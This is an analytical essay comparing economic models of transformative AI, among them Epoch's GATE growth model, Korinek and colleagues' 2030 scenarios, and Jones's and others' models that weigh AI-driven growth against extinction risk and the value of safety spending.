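GATE combines people and digital workers in one measure of labor, which then produces output together with ordinary capital:

labor input = [average over all tasks of (people + digital workers)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

output = A × (labor input)^0.65 × (capital)^0.35

A is a fixed level of technology. The parameter ρ measures how easily one task can replace another. Its default is −0.65, and any negative value means that tasks complement each other, so the tasks that only people can do limit how much the rest can add to output. Economists call this a Baumol effect. In the default run, workers whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks, which weakens this effect.

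In GATE, as in DICE, a social planner with perfect foresight makes all the choices. The planner decides how much the world consumes, how much it invests in chips, research and ordinary capital, and how to divide compute between training and running AI. The consumption elasticity is 1.45, close to the 1.5 in DICE-2023, but the planner discounts future welfare by 5 percent a year, compared with 1 percent in DICE. Epoch based the 5 percent on studies of the whole discount rate, which already allows for growth. GATE's welfare formula allows for growth separately, so the planner is probably too impatient. A more patient planner would invest even more in AI.

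### Results of the default run

*GATE* reports that investment in computing may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025. During automation, growth is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3 percent a year.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) find in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. "Explosive" growth, which they define as more than 30 percent a year, requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had expected Baumol effects to hold growth back much longer.

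A short calculation helps explain the result. Suppose AI does 30 percent of tasks with unlimited digital workers, and people share the other 70 percent. With ρ at −0.65, labor input is about 2.5 times what people could supply alone. If capital stays the same, output is 1.8 times as large, which amounts to growth of about 22 percent a year over three years. Automating a given share of tasks can raise output only so far, so the yearly growth rate depends on how quickly AI automates more of them.

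Epoch built three optional add-ons to slow growth in the model. One makes the planner underestimate the returns to research, since a firm captures only part of the benefit of its discoveries. Another makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The third prevents displaced workers from changing tasks. With all three turned on, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, and explosive growth begins around full automation.

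### Changing three inputs

The table shows the results of GATE's equations at both ends of Epoch's ranges. These are partial calculations, since in a full run the planner would also change investment.

| | Slow end | Default | Fast end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute needed for full automation** | 10^41 | 10^36.5 | 10^33 |
| Training run that automates 30% of tasks, relative to the largest before 2025 | 2 million times | 5,000 times | 50 times |
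| **Substitution between tasks (ρ)** | −5 | −0.65 | −0.2 |
| Largest possible labor input with 30% of tasks automated, relative to people alone | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 8.5 times |
| **Adjustment-cost exponent** | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Cost per chip of adding the whole existing stock in a year, relative to the normal price | 24 times | 10 times | 4 times |

The compute requirement affects timing most. It changes the size of the necessary training run by a factor of almost 40,000, and it is the input Epoch knows least about.

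How easily one task can substitute for another matters more as automation spreads. With 90 percent of tasks automated, labor input can rise to 345 times what people could supply alone at the default value for substitution, but only to 16 times at the slow end of the range. Epoch derived the default from estimates for the whole economy, so it is weak evidence about substitution between tasks. Potlogea and Ho nevertheless found that a large acceleration usually occurred even with much stricter bottlenecks.

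Adjustment costs represent the difficulty of expanding chip factories quickly. With the published equation and default values, raising annual spending on chips from $200 billion to $25 trillion buys only about four times as many chips. The planner still invests on that scale because the world pays about $50 trillion a year for human labor, and full automation would capture much of that value.

### Weak evidence for the automation curve

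Nobody has measured how much computing power it takes to automate the work of a lawyer or a plumber. Epoch took its central value for full automation from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who made several estimates by comparing AI with the human brain and with evolution. The range for the computing power needed spans eight powers of ten. Epoch also admits it has "only weak evidence" about how far below that level automation starts to rise.

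Benzell and Fradkin (2025) criticized this step most sharply in the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Seth Benzell complained that the curve is "not really particularly justified by anything" and wished Epoch had put more thought into it and less into the details of computing. He also said he had no idea where the initial 10 percent came from. That second criticism was too harsh, because Epoch chose the figure partly to match actual spending on computing and found a similar number in research on how automation changed American work between 1987 and 2017.

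The curve plays the same role in GATE as the damage function does in DICE, and the modelers also chose its shape. Epoch picked a starting point and an end point and connected them with a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Epoch's extrapolation in GATE is much longer than the one in DICE. DICE's damage estimates cover 1 to 4 °C of warming, and the world has already warmed by more than 1 °C. GATE's end point is more than ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest training run at the start of the simulation. The automation curve also affects GATE's results more than the damage curve affects DICE's. Climate damage reduces output by 5 percent in 2100 in the DICE-2023 baseline, while the automation curve determines whether GATE's economy grows at an ordinary rate or doubles every few years.

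Epoch also assumes that AI can eventually do every task, so GATE can't show whether full automation is possible. In the uncertainty add-on, the planner accounts for the chance that automation will stop at a lower share of tasks, but in the simulation it never does.

AI modelers could get evidence sooner than climate economists, who may wait decades to observe the damage from 3 °C of warming. AI developers train much larger systems every few years, and if economists tracked which tasks those systems took over, they could correct the lower part of the curve fairly soon.

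### The first two years

In the default run, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. By Epoch's figures, the world saves about 27 percent of its output, so AI investment would use nearly all the money available for houses, roads and ordinary machines. Epoch put actual spending by major AI firms at about $200 billion in 2024. Stargate, a data-center project led by OpenAI, was a $500 billion commitment, equal to 2 percent of the planner's 2025 figure.

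Potlogea and Ho tried to explain the gap between modeled and actual investment. The add-on for research benefits barely changed the modeled investment for 2025. Adding uncertainty lowered it to about 15 percent of output, still far above actual investment. They suggest that investors may also fear regulation, high taxes or the cost of robots, but admit they can't identify the main cause. They still count the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

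That conclusion gives the model too much credit. The planner knows the automation curve in advance and collects all the benefits of automation, while a real investor knows much less and has to compete for profits. Barrage and Nordhaus at least make DICE's interest rate match the returns people actually earn. Epoch can't do this because GATE doesn't calculate interest rates, wages or prices.

DICE has a baseline as well as an optimal path, but the default run of GATE has only the planner's path. Nobody treats low real-world carbon taxes as a failure of DICE, because its optimal path is a recommendation. But *GATE* says the planner's path may be a reasonable forecast if the important markets are competitive. As a forecast, the path was wrong about investment from the first year.

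Growth of 23 percent in 2027 is also extremely unlikely given how little AI had raised productivity by mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from estimates of AI use in the United States at that time. AI affected about 14 percent of tasks, and workers or firms used it in about a tenth of the cases where those tasks came up, or 1.4 percent of all work. If each task gains as much as Korinek and colleagues assume, AI had raised productivity by 0.3 to 0.4 percent in total.

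However, the failure is weak evidence about the automation curve. The world did not build the computing power projected in the default run, so nobody could see how much work it would have automated.

Epoch AI warns users that the results are conditional on the model's assumptions and should not be read as its own forecasts. It considers the general patterns more reliable than the numbers. It also warns that the solver can fail to find the best plan, and advises users to change the inputs slightly when a result looks strange. Potlogea and Ho call the 23 percent figure "extremely unlikely."

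### Reviewers on bottlenecks and harms

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch, admired its treatment of computing and thought it publishable in a leading journal. His main concern about its predictions was that ρ never changes. AI might first make experienced professionals more valuable by doing routine work, then become good enough to supervise or replace them. A fixed ρ can't represent that reversal, and Golub thought that allowing for it could change the model's qualitative results. *GATE* accepts that these relationships are probably more complex than one parameter can represent and likely to change over time.

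Benzell and Fradkin similarly complained that the equation gives every pair of tasks the same ease of substitution, so trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus as easily as washing hair does for cutting it. As Fradkin conceded, macroeconomists often make this simplification, but it matters more in a model whose results depend on which tasks remain. He also doubted that automating a task always raises productivity much. Software now writes his podcast's transcripts, but without it the podcast would probably have no transcripts.

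Some AI researchers think GATE is too cautious because they expect AI to improve its own software very quickly, without needing many more chips or a much larger economy. GATE also leaves out any effect of AI on research outside chips and software. Potlogea and Ho are reassured that GATE is criticized from both sides, and they argue that adding more and more bottlenecks could amount to forcing the model to give a preferred answer. But opposite errors don't necessarily cancel, and the model should include real bottlenecks regardless of how they change the result.

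Golub's other major objection was that GATE leaves out harm. AI research could make it easier to lose control of weapons or biological hazards, and it could destabilize governments. The companies that pay for the research bear little of that harm, just as they receive only part of the benefit. The research add-on counts only the benefit they don't receive, so it always implies that firms invest too little. Golub thought slower development might be better for society. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge in passing that the case for more investment has to be weighed against such harms.

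This is the largest difference between GATE and DICE. Without a damage function, DICE's planner would have had no reason to cut emissions. GATE's planner likewise has no safety reason to slow down, because apart from a distant limit on waste heat, more computing does no harm in the model. GATE includes the benefits of AI but omits most of its harms, much as the oil industry's consultants counted the costs of climate policy but ignored its benefits. GATE therefore can't show whether faster development is worth the risk.

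### Scenarios without probabilities

Korinek and colleagues have no planner and no equation for computing power. Their model covers the United States until 2030 and divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62 percent of workers, and AI affects only their tasks. Workers who lose those jobs have to search for others, often in the second group. To a first approximation,

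productivity gain = 0.6 × m × d × a

Here 0.6 is labor's share of income, m is the share of tasks that AI affects, d is how often people or firms use AI for those tasks, and a is the logarithmic gain from each use. In the middle scenario, 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 gives about 3.2 percent. GDP rises by more than this, largely because firms add capital to do the automated work.

| In 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
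|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use of AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The scenarios also differ in what share of AI use replaces workers, how many new tasks appear for people and how easily displaced workers find other jobs. In the extreme scenario, total labor income is almost the same as without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they otherwise would, and 18 percent of them are unemployed. Wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher.

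These results depend on how fast the economy can add capital. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9 percent below the path without AI if the supply of capital responds weakly to higher returns, and 30 percent above it if capital is available without limit at the usual return. When wages adjust slowly, unemployment rises more and pay falls less. With fully flexible wages, cognitive workers' pay falls by 42 percent but their unemployment stays below 3 percent. With very rigid wages, their unemployment reaches 24 percent.

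AI does 30 percent of all work in the extreme scenario, which allows a rough comparison with GATE. Growth is then 15 percent a year, compared with more than 20 percent in GATE's default run and 12 percent at 40 percent automation with all the add-ons. The models cover different economies and define automation differently, but they give roughly similar growth rates if AI takes over about a third of work within a few years. GATE calculates when that will happen from an uncertain curve, while Korinek and colleagues assume a pace, which readers can change in an online tool.

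The three scenarios have no probabilities attached. This avoids false precision, much as Barrage and Nordhaus do by publishing the social cost of carbon at several discount rates. But a government deciding how much to spend on retraining or unemployment insurance needs either rough odds or a policy that works tolerably well in all three. Treating the pace of AI as an assumption instead of calculating it within the model also doesn't reduce the uncertainty about it.

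To compare the scenarios with public opinion, the researchers surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted which of eight tasks AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers and how long a displaced worker would take to find a new job. The researchers ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the path without AI, close to the result in the substantial scenario.

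The match arises partly because every run used the substantial scenario's values for the remaining inputs. Respondents also disagreed widely, with the middle half of results ranging from 3 to 19 percent. About 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time, even on tasks suited to it. The survey is useful evidence of what people expect, but it can't show which scenario is most likely.

Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophic risk, along with politics, business cycles and financial crises. The worst outcomes in their model are unemployment and lower pay, though Jones has written separately about AI and human extinction. The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030.

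### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Before either group built its model, Nordhaus had asked whether computers were about to make economic growth accelerate without limit, which he called an economic singularity. In a 2021 article he looked for early signs of it in economic data, such as accelerating productivity growth and a rise in capital's share of income toward 100 percent. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

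Nordhaus's key question was how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it replaces them poorly, they limit growth however cheap computing becomes. GATE also treats tasks as poor substitutes for one another, yet growth still accelerates because AI keeps taking over more tasks until no human bottleneck remains. Nordhaus's reasoning is therefore sound for a technology that always needs people for some of the work, but it doesn't rule out accelerating growth from one that eventually does all of it.

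Nordhaus's data predate ChatGPT, but later evidence shows no singularity either. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the total productivity gain from AI by mid-2026 equals about four or five months of growth without AI, which is 1 percent a year. They also describe AI's effects on the labor market so far as relatively muted. But all three of their scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, and almost all the differences between them appear after 2027. Tests like Nordhaus's would therefore have found no singularity in 2026 even if the economy was following the extreme scenario.

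## Weighing AI's economic gains against catastrophe

GATE leaves out most of AI's harms. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, included the worst of them in the welfare calculation. He asked how long society should use a technology that makes people rich quickly but might kill everyone. Depending on the inputs, the answer is 40 years, four and a half years or not at all.

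### Forty years of AI or none

Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction. If g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, then after T years consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). The planner chooses T to maximize

expected welfare = e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT)) × population / ρ

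Here u is one person's welfare in a year, c₀ is consumption today, and death counts as zero. The planner should stop when

v(c) = g / δ, where v(c) = u(c) / [u′(c) × c]

The quantity v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 each a year, so v is now about 6. Another year of AI therefore costs 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's, and gains 10 percent. As people grow richer, v rises, and the planner stops when it reaches 10.

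How soon that happens depends on the consumption elasticity, which here also measures risk aversion. With a value of 1 (logarithmic utility), people have to become 55 times as rich, which takes 40 years. With a value of 2, a 57 percent increase is enough. Jones reports results for yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent, and the same formula gives the other two rows:

| Yearly risk of extinction | Years of AI use, risk aversion 1 | Total risk | Years of AI use, risk aversion 2 | Total risk |
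|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, a year of AI costs 12 percent of consumption and adds only 10 percent, so the planner never starts using AI at any level of risk aversion. Whether to use AI at all therefore depends on the yearly risk and the growth rate, which are unknown facts, while risk aversion, which is partly a value judgment, determines how long to continue.

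Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up," the same words Pindyck used about climate damage functions. Invented figures are good enough for Jones's purpose, which is to show how much the answer depends on them, but they can't support a recommendation.

The model's value of life is based on what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and applying it to extinction is a further value judgment. In the model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see these as different, which could justify more caution. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues more broadly that a goal expressed only as consumption, utility or survival leaves out much of what makes a life good.

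### When AI also lengthens life

In a second model, Jones replaced the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk of extinction the planner would accept:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
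| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is above 1, the welfare that consumption can provide has an upper limit, so even infinite consumption is worth little more than fast growth. Longer life isn't subject to that limit. In Jones's baseline, future welfare loses 1 percent of its weight each year through discounting (after allowing for births) and another 1 percent through deaths, so a constant stream of welfare is worth 50 undiscounted years (1/0.02). Halving mortality raises this to about 67 years (1/0.015). A planner would accept a 25 percent chance of losing everything for that gain alone, because three quarters of 67 is about 50.

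The result now depends mainly on a medical forecast, since halving mortality would mean an average life of 200 years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a much larger gain in lifespan. He counts only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If advanced AI gave them all the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97 percent.

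If AI added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent. Discounting future years at 3 percent annually, with Bostrom's mortality rates, lowers the limit from 97 to about 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. In many versions of the calculation that include this option, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

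Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to cite the calculation in favor of speed even though it sets aside "almost all moral and practical problems." Bostrom says he is leaving future generations for later work. That omission matters a great deal because extinction would also prevent their lives, which the 97 percent figure gives no weight.

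### What a 1 percent risk is worth

Jones then took it as given that society would develop AI and asked how much to pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which American agencies value a life. If 100 people each face a 1 percent risk of death, one of them will die on average. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent that, or

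1% × $10 million = $100,000 each

That is more than America's annual economic output per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it comes to $5,000 to $10,000 a year, or 6 to 12 percent of annual output per person.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. It extrapolates beyond the evidence, because the $10 million figure comes from much smaller risks. At that rate, a person pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Someone who has already given up most of a year's income will value the remaining dollars more highly, and Jones's full model accounts for this with a risk aversion of 2.

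The model also needs an estimate of what the money achieves:

remaining risk = initial risk × [(1 − m) + m × e^(−a × spending)]

Here m is the share of the risk that money can remove, and a measures how effective the spending is. With the baseline inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changed one input at a time:

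| Input | Baseline | Best spending with a lower value | Best spending with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending | 1% | 8.3% (at 0.5%) | 23.2% (at 2%) |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% (at 20%) | 20.8% (at 80%) |
| Share of that removed by spending one year's output | 50% | 7.2% (at 20%) | 12.5% (at 80%) |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 16.9% (at 5) | 10.2% (at 20) |
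| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% (at $5 million) | 20.2% (at $15 million) |
| Future generations counted | none | – | 29.5% (one generation) |

The first four inputs are factual but unknown. The value of a life is measured from people's preferences, and the weight on future generations is a moral choice.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the first five inputs at random from ranges around the baseline. The risk of extinction, for example, was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs but zero in a third of all runs.

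The best policy is to spend nothing when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Jones notes that this would be the case if spending were five times less effective than in the baseline, or if the initial risk were 0.1 percent. Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be. Jones treated every value between 0 and 99 percent as equally likely, which gives little weight to the possibility that the money achieves almost nothing. The range also excludes spending that increases the risk. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* observed that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of increasing it.

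As a check, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. This shows that societies will pay a lot to avoid a danger of that size. It is weaker evidence about AI, because people had a fair idea of how staying at home would reduce infections.

### Waiting to learn whether AI is harmful

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a wider range of harms, including disinformation and cyberattacks. Each sector of the economy decides when to switch to a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. Every year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming. But if one does come, some sectors will be unable to switch back. The planner adopts the technology in a sector when

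this year's gain in output > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × present value of the lasting loss

In their example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. Half of the sectors using it would then be unable to stop, and would suffer yearly damage of one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 8 percent, and after 40 years to 3 percent. If the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the old one, the best plan takes about 40 years to adopt it everywhere. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the best plan takes almost 60 years.

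A better technology spreads more slowly in this example because the damage grows along with its power. At the 4 percent discount rate that Acemoglu and Lensman use, yearly damage that starts at $1 and grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of $71. If it grows by 3.8 percent a year, the present value is $500. The social cost of carbon is sensitive to the discount rate for the same reason.

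A one-point change in the discount rate is enough to reverse this most surprising finding. At a rate of 5 percent, the adoption rule gives about 36 years for the slower-growing technology and 32 for the faster one, so the better technology spreads sooner. Risk aversion plays no part, because the planner is risk-neutral. The reversal also doesn't depend on changing the chance of disaster, the size of the damage or the difficulty of switching back, all of which are unknown. The model requires a discount rate above the technology's growth rate, so it can't be used for growth as fast as GATE's.

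The general case for caution is stronger. Waiting is valuable whenever a mistake would be hard to undo and more can be learned in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage, and suggest taxing its use or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics* objects that the model relies on the Ramsey growth framework, which economists also use to estimate the social cost of carbon, and argues that this framework has a shaky scientific basis. The objection has some force because of the discount rate's role in the model.

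Another objection is that the model assumes society learns equally fast however few sectors use the technology, whereas some harms may show up only in use. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption could teach society more, and leave this for later research. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that making companies liable for harm after it occurs often works better than restricting a technology in advance, though liability can't help with extinction because no one would survive to sue.

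### Near dangers and long futures

Much of the climate dispute was about how to value harm a century away. Stern's discount rate of 1.4 percent makes such harm count 53 times as much as Nordhaus's 5.5 percent does. For harm ten years away, the ratio is only 1.5. Pure time preference matters even less over that period, since Stern's 0.1 percent a year reduces the weight of future welfare by 1 percent and Nordhaus's 1.5 percent reduces it by 14 percent. A government that expects an AI catastrophe within ten years therefore does not need to settle most of that argument.

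*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows the difference within a single model. It assumes that AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and sets risk aversion at 1.5. If extinction can happen only at the start, the planner accepts a risk of 0.28 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent and 0.08 percent at a rate of 0.2 percent. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner wants AI-driven growth to last at least 118 years first at the 5 percent rate and at least 3,567 years at the 0.2 percent rate.

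Discounting still matters when the catastrophe is near but its consequences last. Time preference cancels out in the simplest of Jones's models, where the gains and losses both last forever, but not in the version with longer lives. When Jones discounted the future much less, the acceptable risk for halved mortality and infinite consumption rose from 30 to 91 percent at a risk aversion of 2. Without the longer lives, it fell from 7 to 3 percent. Part of the rise to 91 percent comes from counting the extra people alive when fewer die each year, and whether to count them is another moral choice.

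Risk aversion matters in AI models as it does in climate models, but it often has the opposite effect. In the climate models, a high consumption elasticity usually weakens the case for cutting emissions, because people in the future are richer. In Jones's models, it strengthens the case for restraint by making extra wealth less valuable. Someone who shared Nordhaus's 2008 value of 2 would favor a gradual climate policy and a very cautious AI policy. Jones assigns death a utility of zero, so the loss is finite, unlike the loss in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

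The value of a year of life can matter as much as risk aversion. With a discount rate of 3 percent, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner tolerates an immediate extinction risk of 45 percent when risk aversion is 1, but almost none when it is 2. Their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work. Putting Jones's figure into their equations changes the results considerably:

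| Risk aversion | Tolerated risk in Growiec and Prettner | With a year of life worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Higher risk aversion still lowers the tolerated risk, but most of the sharp drop comes from the starting level of consumption. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their 0.28 percent limit supports that conclusion only weakly, because it implies a value of life far above the one implied by what people pay to protect themselves.

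### How fast can safety research work?

Jones's first paper treats the danger as fixed, although it mentions that safety research might reduce it. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the model to allow pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had made the model miss better solutions, and that a pause is optimal in the corrected version in some cases.

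Slowing AI development gives researchers more time, but it also prolongs exposure to each dangerous system. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) concludes that which effect is larger depends on the danger and on how productive safety research is, and that this is a question about facts, "not about preferences."

Gan (2026) asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* how productive that research has to be. The numbers are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the paper's scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator wants to keep the risk near 1 percent a month without delaying development by more than a year, because a longer delay might let a rival catch up.

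The final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. That would take about 17 months if the company devoted all its computing power to safety, and development can last no more than 30 months. Both promises can therefore hold only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. The company could keep them by first putting all its computing power into safety research, then following the full-speed path some months late. By then it would have more computing power, so the path would take a smaller share and leave the rest for safety research and customers. This plan works if safety research is at least about 21 percent more productive than the minimum. At that level, if all the spare computing power goes to safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value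 they would otherwise get from AI over five years.

Gan doesn't convert lives into dollars, so the result doesn't depend on an assumed value of life or degree of risk aversion. Whoever sets the limit has to make those judgments instead, as with a temperature target. The productivity of safety research is still a guess, but Gan calculates how wrong the guess can be before the promises fail.

In all these models except Gan's and part of Acemoglu and Lensman's, a planner who cares about everyone makes the decision. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) replaces the planner with competing companies. When the market is large enough, the companies race to build human-level AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Better estimates of the danger wouldn't stop such a race, because each company would still expect to do worse by holding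 back alone.
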